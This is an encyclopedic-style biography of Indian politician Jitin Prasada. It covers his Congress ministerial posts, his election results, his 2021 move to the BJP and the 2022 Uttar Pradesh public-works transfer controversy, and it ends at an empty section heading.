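# Jitin Prasada's political career: from Congress minister to India's Minister of State for Electronics and IT

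## Education, first elections and four ministries under Congress, 1973–2014

Jitin Prasada (born 29 November 1973) is an Indian politician from Uttar Pradesh who represents Pilibhit in Parliament. Since June 2024 he has been Minister of State for Commerce and Industry and for Electronics and Information Technology, in a government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He spent the first twenty years of his career in the Indian National Congress, the BJP's main national rival, and held four junior ministerial posts in Congress-led governments between 2008 and 2014.

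### Parliament and ministerial rank

The Lok Sabha is the directly elected lower house of India's Parliament. Each of its 543 constituencies elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Uttar Pradesh has 80 of the seats.

The United Progressive Alliance (UPA), a coalition led by Congress, governed from 2004 to 2014 with Manmohan Singh as prime minister. In the 2004 election it won 221 seats, 145 of them for Congress, against 189 for the alliance around the BJP, according to *All India Lok Sabha Result 2004*, a tabulation by the Indian election-research programme Lokniti. The government needed the support of 272 members for a majority, so Singh relied on left-wing parties that backed it without joining.

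Ministers in India's national government, known as the Union government, hold one of three main ranks. Cabinet ministers head the large ministries and sit in the Cabinet, which makes the government's major decisions. A Minister of State with independent charge runs a ministry without a cabinet minister above them and attends Cabinet meetings when that ministry's business comes up. An ordinary Minister of State works under a cabinet minister, attends Cabinet meetings only by invitation and decides only what the senior minister has delegated. Much of the job is answering questions in Parliament, meeting foreign visitors and speaking for the ministry at public events.

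Prasada has held only this last rank in the Union government, so his signature on an agreement is good evidence that he represented a ministry but rather weak evidence that he decided its policy.

### Family and education

Prasada came into politics through his father. Jitendra Prasada won the Lok Sabha seat of Shahjahanpur, in central Uttar Pradesh, four times between 1971 and 1999, and rose to vice-president of Congress. In November 2000 he stood against Sonia Gandhi for the party presidency and lost. According to a news-agency profile published by NDTV, his fortunes in the party collapsed after that contest. He died on 16 January 2001. Later that year Jitin, aged 27, became a general secretary of the Indian Youth Congress, the party's youth wing. According to the same profile, which also appeared as The Week's *Jitin Prasad* (2024), three generations of the family were in Congress.

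According to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry's official profile, *Jitin Prasada*, he finished at the Doon School, a boarding school in Dehradun, in 1992. He then took an honours degree in commerce at Shri Ram College of Commerce in Delhi (1992–95) and an MBA at the International Management Institute, also in Delhi (1995–97).

His birthplace is uncertain. *Jitin Prasada* (Ashraf, 2024), a biography on the news site Oneindia, gives New Delhi, while other accounts give Shahjahanpur. The ministry lists a permanent address in Shahjahanpur but no place of birth. A family home there doesn't settle the question, because his father spent much of his working life in New Delhi.

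### Shahjahanpur, 2004

Prasada first stood for Parliament in 2004, at age 30, in his father's old constituency. The Election Commission of India's *Statistical Report on General Elections, 2004 to the 14th Lok Sabha* lists him as Kunwar Jitin Prasad in the official returns. He won 220,763 of 633,853 valid votes, or 34.83%, though some accounts give 34.82%.

Prasada won with a third of the vote because his opponents split the rest. Ram Murti Singh Verma of the Samajwadi Party, a regional party strong in Uttar Pradesh, came second with 138,931 votes, 81,832 behind Prasada. The Bahujan Samaj Party, whose base is among lower-caste voters, took 127,472 and the BJP 103,541. Another 22 candidates shared the remainder.

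Prasada took the Shahjahanpur seat back for Congress in 2004. His father had won it in 1999, but Verma was the sitting member by 2004. Firstpost's *Shahjahanpur Lok Sabha Constituency* misleadingly describes Prasada as having retained the seat for Congress.

The party seems to have contributed little to this result, judging by the neighbouring seats. In Kheri, the Congress candidate got 19,747 votes, under 3% of the total, according to the Election Commission's returns, and the party's candidate in Shahabad did about as badly. There was no regional swing to Congress that could have helped a newcomer. The family's standing in Shahjahanpur is the likelier explanation, although vote totals cannot separate the appeal of the family name from that of the candidate or the effect of a good local campaign.

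### Delimitation and the move to Dhaurahra

He could not defend his home seat because a 2008 delimitation order reserved Shahjahanpur for the Scheduled Castes, communities that historically suffered untouchability. The order replaced a map from 1976, redrawing constituency boundaries and revising the list of reserved seats to reflect population changes. Everyone in a reserved constituency can vote, but only members of the Scheduled Castes could stand in Shahjahanpur. Prasada is a Brahmin, and the 2004 returns listed him in the general category, so he was ineligible.

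The same exercise created the nearby constituency of Dhaurahra, which dates from 2008 and covers parts of Lakhimpur Kheri and Sitapur districts, according to DNA's *Dhaurahra Lok Sabha election result 2019* (2019). Prasada moved there for the 2009 election, the first held on the new boundaries. His promises included converting Lakhimpur Kheri's metre-gauge railway to the broad gauge of the main network.

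He won easily, with about 51.5% of the vote. Elections.in, a private results site, lists 391,391 votes for him, 206,882 for Rajesh Verma of the Bahujan Samaj Party and 102,898 for the Samajwadi candidate. His margin was therefore 184,509, which matches the 1.84 lakh (184,000) in DNA's account. Unlike the 2004 figures, these lack official backing.

The result was much stronger than his first, and it came in a constituency his father had never represented. Congress also improved nationally, rising to 206 seats. The Samajwadi Party's Mithlesh Kumar won the newly reserved Shahjahanpur seat.

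### Steel, 2008–2009

Singh had already appointed Prasada Minister of State for Steel in April 2008, when he was 34 and one of the youngest ministers. NDTV's profile gets both the title and the year wrong, calling him minister of steel in 2004. The steel minister was Ram Vilas Paswan, whose party had brought four seats to the coalition.

His early appearances were ceremonial. A photograph in the Archives of Contemporary India shows him with Singh in Ranchi on 22 April 2008 for the start of an expansion of the Bokaro steel plant. Its caption names Subodh Kant Sahai as Minister of State with independent charge for food processing, but Prasada only as Minister of State for Steel.

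A steel plant planned for Behjam, a village in Lakhimpur Kheri, matters more for his career. The Steel Authority of India (SAIL), a state-owned producer under the ministry, intended the plant to turn steel from its main works into reinforcing bars for construction. Rawat (2009), in *SAIL to set up Rs 85 cr unit in UP*, put the cost at 85 crore rupees (850 million), the capacity at 100,000 tonnes a year and the building time at 18 months. Paswan asked SAIL to raise the budget to 100 crore.

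Steel Minister Paswan laid the foundation stone for SAIL's Lakhimpur Kheri processing unit on 16 February 2009, and Prasada attended, according to *Steel Minister Lays Foundation Stone for SAIL’s Lakhimpur Kheri Processing Unit* (2009), a notice from AIST, an American steel-industry association. Prasada was still the member for Shahjahanpur, and the local member at the ceremony was Ravi Prakash Verma, of Kheri. One account of Prasada's career mistakenly has him laying the stone in 2008 and calls Dhaurahra "his constituency" at the time. The error in the year may come from the SAIL board's approval of the plant in principle in 2008, which the Ministry of Steel's *Installation of New Steel Processing Units* (2012) confirms.

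Behjam may well be in the new Dhaurahra seat, which had been drawn up by then and which Prasada won three months later. One hint is that Dhaurahra's present member, Anand Bhadauria, asked the government about the plant in 2024. If it is, the account has the right place but gives Prasada the seat too early. The timing would also have suited a candidate about to introduce himself to new voters, though nothing in the official answers shows that he chose the site.

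The plant project failed. The Ministry of Steel explained in its reply to Bhadauria, *Setting up of Steel Processing Unit* (2024), that SAIL had entered a joint venture to build the plant in 2012, then found it unviable, and decided in 2020 to leave the venture. Prasada had left the ministry in May 2009, so the failure is weak evidence about his work there, but it means that the best-documented local project of his time at Steel cannot count as an achievement.

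### Petroleum and Natural Gas, 2009–2011

After the 2009 election Prasada moved to the Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas, under Murli Deora, where his most visible task was selling exploration rights. Under the New Exploration Licensing Policy (NELP), the government divided promising areas into blocks and invited companies to bid for them. A winning company signed a production-sharing contract, under which it paid for the search, recovered its costs from any oil or gas it found, and split the remaining profit with the state.

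The eighth round, NELP-VIII, had opened on 9 April 2009, some weeks before Prasada arrived. That August he led the roadshows in North America. At a roundtable in Houston on 21 August, he told investors that the policy environment was attractive and that the government had assured them a seven-year tax holiday on commercial production of both oil and gas, according to domain-b's *Houston roadshow for NELP-VIII and CBM-IV a big draw* (2009). Tax exemptions are the finance ministry's responsibility, so Prasada was announcing a decision of the government as a whole.

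More than two dozen energy companies, including Exxon Mobil, BP and Total, attended the roadshows in Houston and Calgary, according to Rediff's *NELP auction* (2009). Prasada, who was promoting the auction, called the response overwhelming, but attending did not commit a company to bid.

In November he explained the round to Parliament in a written reply on behalf of the Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas. Varun Gandhi, a BJP member whom Prasada would succeed in Pilibhit in 2024, had asked whether the government planned to introduce NELP-VIII and what it was doing to make exploration licensing more transparent and competitive. The reply, *Introduction of NELP* (2009), gave the opening date and the 70 blocks on offer: 24 in deep water, 28 in shallow water and 18 on land.

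### Road Transport and Highways, 2011–2012

In January 2011 Singh moved him to Road Transport and Highways, under C. P. Joshi. Official photographs show Prasada receiving Vietnam's president, Truong Tan Sang, at an air force station in Delhi on 11 October 2011, and meeting Ken Okuda, a Japanese minister responsible for public works, on 1 May 2012.

Governments often send junior ministers from any department to receive a visiting head of state, so the Vietnamese visit has no particular bearing on roads. The meeting with Okuda did fall within the ministry's field. Neither event shows which highway matters, if any, Joshi had delegated to Prasada, whose own role is harder to make out in this post than in the other three.

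### Human Resource Development, 2012–2014

In October 2012, Prasada took his last post under Congress, in the Ministry of Human Resource Development, as India's education ministry was then called. M. M. Pallam Raju headed the ministry.

On 20 February 2013, during British prime minister David Cameron's visit to India, Prasada signed two memoranda of understanding with David Willetts, Britain's minister for universities and science. One concerned community colleges and the other a programme to train school leaders, according to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *India and United Kingdom sign two MoUs* (2013). Such memoranda set out what governments intend to do together and are seldom binding. A Ministry of Education photograph (2013) shows the two men exchanging the documents. DNA's *India, Britain sign MoUs on education*, which relies on the education ministry's statement, focuses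 on the colleges.

At the meeting, Prasada noted Cameron's remarks about admitting more Indian students to Britain and making visas easier to get, and he raised the English-proficiency tests that applicants had to take. This is one of the few known occasions in these six years when he pressed a point with a foreign government, although Britain's interior ministry handled visas and Willetts could not have granted much on the spot.

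He stayed in the post until the UPA lost power in May 2014, in an election that also cost him Dhaurahra.

### The hospitals and schools

The official profile makes a larger claim about these years than any of the ministerial releases do. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry credits Prasada with being "instrumental" in setting up a list of local institutions, several of them linked to state-owned companies:

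| Institution | Place | Company | Ministry over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shroff Charity Eye Hospital | Mohammadi, Lakhimpur Kheri | Oil India | Petroleum |
| 25-bed hospital | Isanagar, Lakhimpur Kheri | ONGC, an oil and gas producer | Petroleum |
| 25-bed hospital | Maigalganj, Lakhimpur Kheri | GAIL, a gas company | Petroleum |
| Community school | Laharpur Road, Sitapur | ONGC | Petroleum |
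| Primary school | Maholi, Sitapur | NMDC, an iron-ore miner | Steel |

The list also includes ten private primary schools in Shahjahanpur district, as well as flood-relief and health camps, but does not link either to a company. It does not include the Behjam steel plant.

All four companies were under ministries in which Prasada served, and every institution in the table is in one of the two districts that Dhaurahra partly covers. Elections.in lists Mohammadi and Maholi among the state-assembly seats that make up the constituency. State-owned companies in India commonly pay for clinics and schools as part of their social spending, and a junior minister is well placed to suggest locations. The dates are consistent with this for the petroleum companies, because Prasada held both the Dhaurahra seat and the post at Petroleum from May 2009 to January 2011. They are less consistent for the NMDC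 school, because he left Steel in the same month he won Dhaurahra.

The overlap of places and portfolios makes the claim plausible but does not confirm it. The list comes from the ministry in which Prasada now serves. It gives no opening dates or costs and does not explain what "instrumental" means, which could be anything from securing the money to writing a letter of support. Company accounts or local reporting from the time could settle whether the institutions opened as described and what he did to bring them about.

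## Election defeats, dissent in Congress and the move to the BJP, 2014–2021

Prasada lost three elections between 2014 and 2019, all of them to the BJP, and in June 2021 he joined it.

| Year | Seat | Prasada's votes | Share | Place | BJP winner's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Dhaurahra, Lok Sabha | 170,994 | 16.13% | Fourth | 360,357 |
| 2017 | Tilhar, state assembly | 76,065 | 37.24% | Second | 81,770 |
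| 2019 | Dhaurahra, Lok Sabha | 162,856 | 15.31% | Third | 512,905 |

### Three defeats

In 2014 Rekha Verma won Dhaurahra for the BJP with 34% of the vote, up from about 3% for the party five years earlier. Prasada's vote fell by more than 220,000, and he came fourth, behind the Bahujan Samaj Party and the Samajwadi Party as well. Across Uttar Pradesh, the BJP won 71 of the 80 seats and Congress won two. DNA puts the Congress share of the state's vote at 7.53%, less than half of Prasada's share in Dhaurahra, so he probably kept some personal following. He still lost his deposit, which candidates forfeit if they win less than a sixth of the valid votes.

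He came closest to winning in 2017 in Tilhar, a state assembly seat in Shahjahanpur district. He lost by 5,705 votes to the BJP's Roshan Lal Verma, who took 40.03% of the vote, according to Indiastat's *Tilhar Assembly Factbook*. Congress had allied with the Samajwadi Party, so he did not face a Samajwadi candidate, but the alliance won only 54 seats in the state to the BJP's 312, according to The Quint (2017), an Indian news site.

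The Quint's *Jitin Prasada Joins BJP* later attributed his better showing in Tilhar largely to the alliance with the Samajwadi Party, and the next election there, in 2022, supports that. Congress ran without the Samajwadi Party and got 3,082 votes, or 1.44%, according to Oneindia, while the Samajwadi candidate got 41.71%. The comparison is imperfect because the Samajwadi candidate, Roshan Lal Verma, had changed parties and presumably brought some of his own voters with him.

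In 2019 Prasada stood in Dhaurahra again. Elections.in's *Dhaurahra Parliamentary Constituency Election and Results Update* lists 162,727 machine votes and 129 postal votes for him, and its figures for the two leading candidates match DNA's. He rose to third place despite winning about 8,000 fewer votes than in 2014, because the Samajwadi Party backed the Bahujan Samaj candidate instead of running its own, but he lost his deposit again.

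### The rumours of March 2019

Press reports suggest that Prasada almost left Congress before that vote. On 22 March 2019, after Congress had named him as its candidate, several television channels reported that he might join the BJP. He was apparently unhappy at not being promoted. Firstpost reported that his contemporaries had become party chiefs or taken charge of the party's affairs in various states, while the actor-politician Raj Babbar kept the Uttar Pradesh post for which Prasada's name had come up.

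Prasada dismissed the questions as hypothetical and said he was answerable to himself, according to NDTV's *Hypothetical Questions* (2019). The next day he called the reports rumours and said he could not comment on them. Omar Abdullah, a Kashmiri politician, publicly asked why Prasada did not simply deny them.

According to a news-agency report carried by Firstpost (2019), Congress leaders persuaded Prasada to stay. Jyotiraditya Scindia, another Congress leader of his generation, met him that Friday afternoon to placate him, and Prasada relented in the evening after Ahmed Patel, a party veteran, spoke to him. Scindia left Congress for the BJP a year later.

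### The Brahmin Chetna Parishad

Prasada's main cause in these years was the treatment of Brahmins, who stand at the top of the traditional caste order and make up 10 to 12% of Uttar Pradesh's population. The cause began as party strategy. When Mehta (2016) interviewed him for *Last Brahmin CM of Uttar Pradesh was 27 years ago*, he was vice-president of the Congress campaign committee for the state, and the party was sponsoring Brahmin conferences.

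Prasada launched the Brahmin Chetna Parishad (Brahmin Awareness Council) on 6 July 2020, according to ThePrint (2020). In an interview with Mishra (2020), *Brahmins feel UP govt is treating them unfairly*, he dated it to 2017, when he had held conferences of his own. Both dates can be right if the conferences came first and the formal council later.

Prasada accused the BJP state government of Yogi Adityanath, chief minister since 2017, of giving Brahmins token posts and ignoring a disproportionate number of killings. Adityanath comes from the Thakurs, an upper caste that competes with Brahmins for influence. Prasada also demanded the return of a state holiday for Parshuram, a warrior-saint whom Brahmins revere. That October he announced teams of 20 volunteers, including lawyers, in every district to help Brahmin families in court, and named heads for 25 districts, according to ThePrint's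 *‘T-20’ teams across UP for legal aid to Brahmins*.

The evidence for targeted killing of Brahmins was thin. Prasada told ThePrint that data supported him, but the cases he cited did not establish a caste motive. One victim was a journalist who had allegedly fallen out with land racketeers, and the motive for the murder of a family of four was unknown. ThePrint quoted Rajendra Nath Tripathi, head of a Brahmin association, as saying in 2020 that more than 500 Brahmins had been killed in two years, and in 2021 that more than 500 had been killed in four years. Official figures put murders in Uttar Pradesh at more than 3,000 a year, so 500 Brahmin victims in four years would be a share of murders well below the Brahmin share of the population.

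Critics thought Prasada was exploiting the death of Vikas Dubey, a Brahmin gangster whom police shot in July 2020, a week after his gang had ambushed and killed several policemen. But Prasada launched the council between the ambush and Dubey's death, which suggests that the death did not prompt it. Magzter's *WOOING THE BRAHMIN VOTER* dates the start of his campaign to August, which seems to be a month late. Dubey's death made Brahmin grievances a major subject in state politics, and this helped the campaign.

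The state Congress stayed out of Prasada's efforts. He told Mishra that this was natural because he was acting in a personal capacity. He may have minded more in private. After he left the party, state Congress leaders told The Free Press Journal that he had accused colleagues of failing to support his efforts.

### The letter of the 23

A month after the launch, Prasada and 22 other Congress leaders wrote to Sonia Gandhi asking for party reform. She had been interim president since 2019, when her son Rahul resigned over the election defeat.

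The best date for the letter is 7 August 2020, which comes from the signatories. In Outlook's *Letter By 23 Congress Leaders Was 'Not Against Sonia But Rahul’s Episodic*, they said that Ghulam Nabi Azad, a former chief minister, sent it that day after hearing that Sonia Gandhi was home from hospital, and sent a reminder on 17 August. Scroll.in's *Congress leaders write to Sonia Gandhi demanding radical changes in party*, relying on NDTV, gives 15 August. A news-agency story in Telangana Today's *Congress leader Jitin Prasada joins BJP* (2021) gives October 2020, which is impossible because the Congress Working Committee, the party's top executive body, discussed the letter on 24 August. The committee's resolution in Indian National Congress' *The need of the hour is to fight for the cause* (2020) confirms that discussion.

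The signatories wanted a full-time, visible president, a board to make decisions collectively, and elections for the Working Committee and for state and local party chiefs. According to Scroll.in's *Congress leaders’ letter to Sonia Gandhi says party has been in steady*, they complained that money and powerful patrons now decided who ran bodies such as the Youth Congress, where Prasada had started. They promised the Gandhi family a lasting place in the leadership. They also listed the BJP's "divisive agenda" among the dangers facing India.

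Prasada's signature drew attention because he had been part of Rahul Gandhi's circle. In 2017 he had moved a resolution urging Rahul to take over as party president.

The Working Committee asked Sonia Gandhi to stay on and warned that it would let no one weaken the leadership. Two days later, the Congress unit in Lakhimpur Kheri, one of the two districts in Prasada's old constituency, called for his expulsion. The Quint reported that its members cited his father's challenge to Sonia Gandhi as proof that his family had always opposed hers. According to The Sentinel, workers shouted slogans against him at the party office. Kapil Sibal, a former minister who had also signed, publicly defended him.

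Prasada blamed rival local factions for the resolution. He said he had "full faith" in both Gandhis and that critics were misconstruing the letter, according to Scroll.in's *Letter written to Sonia Gandhi ‘misconstrued’, it was to revitalise Congress*.

### In charge of West Bengal

Sonia Gandhi promoted him instead of expelling him. On 11 September 2020 she removed Azad as a general secretary but put Prasada in charge of the party's affairs in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and West Bengal, which was to elect a new assembly the next spring. Lokmat Times' *Dissenters fate* (2020) called the choice confusing. A leader in charge of a state represents the national party there and has a say in candidates and alliances, but the state unit has its own president, who in West Bengal was Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury.

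The two men disagreed over candidates and alliances. The most contentious ally was the Indian Secular Front, a new party led by the Muslim cleric Abbas Siddiqui. The Quint's *Ahead of UP Polls, Rahul Gandhi’s Ex-Aide Jitin Prasada Joins BJP* reports that Prasada publicly criticised this alliance, but in the tweet it quotes he defended it, writing that Congress made such decisions in its own best interests and asking everyone to join hands. He reportedly criticised the alliance after the election.

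Congress won no seats, down from 44 in 2016. Chowdhury's supporters accused Prasada of keeping national leaders away from the campaign. He had held the post for less than eight months and did not control the state unit, so the result is weak evidence about his abilities as an organiser. Still, it was a fourth failure after his three defeats. Congress left the post vacant until the end of 2021, according to Lokmat Times' *Congress names Chella Kumar as interim in charge of West Bengal* (2021).

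### Joining the BJP

On 9 June 2021 Prasada met Home Minister Amit Shah at Shah's residence, where Railway Minister Piyush Goyal was also present. He then joined the BJP at its headquarters, with Goyal present, and afterwards visited the party's president, J. P. Nadda.

Prasada gave two reasons for joining the BJP. He said it was the only truly national party and the only one that worked as an institution, while others depended on personalities or belonged to particular regions. He also said he could no longer protect people's interests or work for them from within Congress. According to Telangana Today, he avoided attacking Congress leaders and said he had thought for a long time before breaking his family's three-generation tie to the party. The Quint quotes him as saying he had spent three decades in Congress, probably a slip for three generations, since he had begun in 2001.

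His account is most convincing on the state of Congress. The letter's signatories had asked for a full-time president, and the party had promised to choose one within six months but still had not done so after ten. His own district unit had also tried to have him expelled. The BJP governed both Uttar Pradesh and India, so a politician who wanted to get things done for voters there had good reason to prefer the BJP.

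Prasada's explanation is less convincing on the BJP. He said he had seen the BJP as the one national party for the last eight to ten years, according to Lokmat Times' *Congress' Jitin Prasada changes camp; joins BJP* (2021). He was a UPA minister when that period began, and it includes three election campaigns against the BJP, his resolution in favour of Rahul Gandhi and a letter condemning the BJP as divisive. He was also joining the party of Adityanath, whose government he had accused less than a year earlier of mistreating Brahmins.

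Sibal, who had defended him in August, now questioned his ideology. According to The Quint's *There Is No Ideology*, Prasada answered that "the only ideology is national interest" and brought up Congress's alliance with the Shiv Sena, a Hindu nationalist party. That was a fair point against Congress, but it did not explain his change of mind about Adityanath.

### Ingratitude or a warning

Several Congress units saw Prasada's move to the BJP as purely self-interested. The Quint reported that the party's Chhattisgarh branch tweeted the Hindi for "ungrateful" and that Lalji Desai, head of its grassroots organisation, called the move a betrayal. Desai also asked whether Prasada had been on the BJP's payroll in West Bengal, though no evidence supports this.

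The charge of opportunism is stronger. Congress had given him posts in four ministries, nominated him again after each of his first two defeats and put him in charge of party affairs in West Bengal weeks after he signed the letter. He left about five weeks after the West Bengal election result and some eight months before the Uttar Pradesh election, when the party had little more to offer him. The Quint reported that he had been in contact with the BJP for around three years and concluded that he was joining the side he expected to win. But frustration with a failing party would also explain the timing, and he may well have had both motives.

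Aditi Singh, then a Congress member of the state assembly, called Prasada's exit a big loss. She said Congress was becoming one family's party and urged it to ask why leaders like him and Scindia were leaving. Singh was hardly neutral, since she joined the BJP herself in November 2021, but other departures fit the pattern she described. Rita Bahuguna Joshi, another prominent Brahmin Congress leader in Uttar Pradesh, had joined the BJP in 2016, and both Azad and Sibal quit Congress in 2022.

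Some Congress supporters drew the opposite lesson. They asked why the party had given responsibility for West Bengal to a man who had lost three elections and criticised it in public, and whether it should reserve such posts for proven loyalists. Accommodating Prasada had clearly failed to keep him in the party. But if Congress promoted only loyalists, it would stop hearing the complaints that Singh wanted it to take seriously.

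### The Brahmin vote and Prasada's influence

Most analysts attributed the BJP's interest in Prasada to caste. About 80% of Brahmins in Uttar Pradesh voted for the party in the 2017 state election, up from 38% in 2012 and 40% in 2007, according to figures from the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, a Delhi research institute, cited in ThePrint's *UP Brahmins in demand for votes. SP, BSP, Congress wooing them*. Assuming Brahmins turn out at the average rate, the BJP would lose between four and five per cent of all votes cast if its support among them fell to the 2012 level. The loss would be greater in the several constituencies where Brahmins make up more than a fifth of voters.

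In mid-2021, the BJP had reason to worry about its Brahmin support. Nine of the 53 ministers in the state government were Brahmins, but only three held important portfolios, and every large opposition party was courting the community. BJP sources told the news agency PTI that Prasada would help keep Brahmins content. The Pioneer's *Brahmins in demand as parties gear up for elections in UP* also described his recruitment as an attempt to resolve the party's internal problems.

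The BJP's risk of losing Brahmin voters may have been smaller than it looked. In Outlook's *Why Are Parties Eyeing Brahmin Votes Ahead Of Uttar Pradesh Polls?*, political scientist Gilles Verniers called the rivalry between Brahmins and Thakurs "a little bit inflated". He argued that the BJP already gave Brahmin voters much of what they wanted and that it was unclear what they would gain from another party.

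Prasada's record gives little reason to think he could win over Brahmin voters. He was a leading figure in the Congress campaign for the 2017 election, which openly courted Brahmins, and the BJP's share of their vote doubled. The Quint called him a political lightweight with no bloc of legislators behind him and said he was not even the foremost Brahmin in the state Congress. It ranked Pramod Tiwari, who had won the same assembly seat nine times in a row, above him. The BJP did not rely on Prasada alone and fielded 68 Brahmin candidates in 2022, according to NDTV.

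The BJP probably gained more from silencing him as a critic than from any votes he could win. His council had been organising protests against the party's state government, and his arrival gave the party a day of good headlines after months of bad ones about Covid-19 and a reported rift between Adityanath and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The party also gave up little to recruit him. The Quint expected him to get an assembly ticket at best, because BJP members already held the Dhaurahra, Shahjahanpur and Kheri seats. Less than four months later, however, he was in Adityanath's cabinet.

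## The Uttar Pradesh cabinet and the Pilibhit election, 2021–2024

Prasada joined Yogi Adityanath's cabinet on 26 September 2021. At the time, he belonged to neither house of the state legislature and had not won an election for twelve years. He headed two departments, one after the other, and left the state government in June 2024 after winning the Pilibhit seat in the Lok Sabha.

### A minister without a seat

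Adityanath appointed seven ministers that day, a few months before the state election. Prasada was the only one with cabinet rank, and the appointments brought the government to its constitutional limit of 60 ministers, according to Firstpost (2021). Caste mattered in the selection. Onmanorama (2021) lists three ministers from backward castes, two from the Scheduled Castes, one from the Scheduled Tribes, and Prasada as the only Brahmin.

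His appointment was lawful because a state minister can serve for up to six consecutive months without a seat in the legislature (Indian Kanoon, *Article 164(4) in Constitution of India*). Prasada therefore had until late March 2022 to find one. Even a chief minister can take office this way, as Tribhuvan Narain Singh did in Uttar Pradesh in October 1970. A Lucknow ratepayer challenged Singh's appointment all the way to the Supreme Court of India and lost.

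Prasada needed only a month. Uttar Pradesh has a directly elected Legislative Assembly and a 100-member upper house, the Legislative Council. Legislators, local councillors, graduates and teachers elect most of the council, but the governor can nominate up to ten members, according to The Siasat Daily's *AMU VC, among 6 names nominated to UP Legislative Council*.

The Ministry of Commerce and Industry wrongly lists Prasada as "elected" to the council on 27 September 2021. Deccan Herald (2021) reported on 27 October, the day he took his oath, that he and three others had entered by nomination the month before. India TV had already reported that the state government was recommending the four names, and DT Next's *Jitin Prasada, three others sworn in as members* reports that Governor Anandiben Patel nominated them. The ministry's date may well be the date of his nomination.

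Prasada's seat was nominated, so no electorate had a say in his return to office. Nominated seats are meant for people with special knowledge or practical experience in literature, science, art, the co-operative movement or social service, but governments often use them for politicians. One of the other three nominees was Sanjay Nishad, the leader of a small party allied with the BJP. Prasada did not stand in the 2022 state election, and the seat allowed him to stay in the cabinet anyway.

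### Technical Education

Adityanath gave Prasada the Technical Education portfolio, which covers the state's polytechnics and engineering colleges, on 27 September 2021, according to The Quint's *Uttar Pradesh*. He held it until 24 March 2022. The Election Commission's code of conduct, which bars new schemes during a campaign, applied from early January, so Prasada had little more than three months of ordinary working time, too short a period to judge his performance.

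The BJP won the election, and on 25 March Adityanath moved him to the Public Works Department (PWD), a far more important post.

### What the Public Works minister controls

The PWD builds and maintains state roads and bridges, some of them through a state-owned bridge corporation. Its engineers do the technical work under a head of department. The principal secretary, a career civil servant, ranks above them, runs the administration and reports to the minister.

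Much of the minister's power lies in approving spending and deciding where senior engineers work, which determines the projects they supervise. According to ThePrint's *Why was Jitin Prasada's OSD removed?*, the department's head transfers junior and assistant engineers. For the higher grades (executive, superintending and chief engineers), the head sends a list to the principal secretary, who can change it, and the minister's office gives final approval. Some cases also go to the chief minister's office.

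### The transfers of 2022

Staff transfers in the Public Works Department (PWD) caused the main controversy of Prasada's time in the state government. On 15 June 2022 the cabinet approved that year's transfer policy, which allowed departments to move up to 20% of staff in each of the two higher civil service groups and up to 10% in each of the two lower ones. The PWD then transferred around 400 engineers according to ThePrint, or more than 150 according to officials quoted elsewhere. Engineers complained that the transfer lists were full of errors.

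Adityanath ordered an inquiry on 12 July. Two senior civil servants, Manoj Kumar Singh and Devesh Chaturvedi, carried it out and reported on 16 July. Two days later the government removed Anil Kumar Pandey, a personal aide Prasada had chosen as his officer on special duty. Most reports date the removal to 18 July, but ThePrint gives 19 July.

The government then suspended five PWD officials and opened a disciplinary inquiry against them, according to Business Standard's *UP CM orders suspension of five PWD officials over irregularities* (2022). They were:

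- Manoj Kumar Gupta, the head of department
- Rakesh Kumar Saxena, engineer-in-chief for projects and planning
- Shailendra Kumar Yadav, senior staff officer
- Pankaj Dixit, administrative officer
- Sanjay Kumar Chaurasia, principal assistant

Suspension in the Indian civil service keeps an official from working during an inquiry and does not establish guilt.

The best-supported finding is that the department transferred more people than the limit allowed. Singh told ThePrint that the committee had recommended cancelling the excess transfers. In a statement carried in NDTV's *5 Senior Officers Under UP Minister Jitin Prasada Suspended Over Irregularities* (2022), the state government referred more generally to "serious irregularities".

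Unnamed officials told ThePrint that the worst excesses were among junior engineers, for whom the limit was 10%. The lists reportedly moved Ghanshyam Das Kaswal, an engineer who had died three years earlier, from Firozabad to Jhansi. They also posted a nonexistent man to Lalitpur and gave at least two engineers postings in two districts each. Some engineers had stayed at headquarters for 12 to 18 years, although the engineers' association said that headquarters staff were usually exempt from the annual transfers.

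The finding that most directly involves Prasada concerns the managing director of the bridge corporation. According to the same officials, the chief minister's office had appointed him, and the PWD transferred him within a year without asking that office. The principal secretary, Narendra Bhooshan, had asked Prasada's office to reconsider two or three senior transfers, including this one, but it ignored the request. One official conceded that the transfer might not have been illegal but thought it improper.

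The Wire reported allegations that people had paid bribes for transfers. It also quoted the government's order on Pandey, which cited complaints against him and recommended a vigilance (anti-corruption) probe. Lokmat Times' *2 UP ministers face the heat over transfers* (2022) reported that the inquiry had found Pandey "directly responsible" for the irregularities. Neither the recommendation nor the reported finding established that he took bribes. ThePrint's sources gave another reason for his removal, the failure to consult the chief minister's office.

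No reported finding named Prasada. Most of the errors were in the junior grades, where his approval was not required, which partly supports him. Saxena's team had prepared the list of junior engineers. A PWD official also argued that a minister need not accept every recommendation and that the senior transfers had broken no rule.

Prasada's responsibility for the senior transfers is harder to rule out. His office made the final decisions on them, and Singh said the committee had found no lapse by officers at the secretariat, where the principal secretary works. Pandey had also worked for Prasada when he was a Union minister, and came to Lucknow on secondment to work for him again. Prasada may have approved the lists without studying them, which would make him careless rather than corrupt. In a similar dispute that month, Brajesh Pathak, the deputy chief minister in charge of health, had apparently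 signed transfer files in a hurry, and Adityanath told all his ministers to read files before signing them. But there is no direct evidence of how Prasada handled the lists.

On 20 July he told reporters that the government had a zero-tolerance policy on corruption, that there would be an impartial inquiry and that any irregular transfers would be changed. He denied being upset and said he had no plans to meet Amit Shah, according to Republic World's *Jitin Prasada asserts 'not upset'; hails Yogi govt's zero-tolerance policy on corruption* (2022). Unnamed sources in India TV's *'UP govt has zero-tolerance policy, action will be taken if needed'* (2022) described him as unhappy with the government's decision. ThePrint later reported that he had gone to Delhi to brief the BJP's national leaders.

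Ajay Kumar Lallu, a former head of the state Congress, demanded Prasada's removal and an investigation by the Central Bureau of Investigation, the Union government's main investigative agency. Adityanath kept Prasada in the post for almost two more years. That suggests the chief minister did not think the affair serious enough to dismiss him, though dismissing a prominent recruit would also have embarrassed the party.

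### Road repairs

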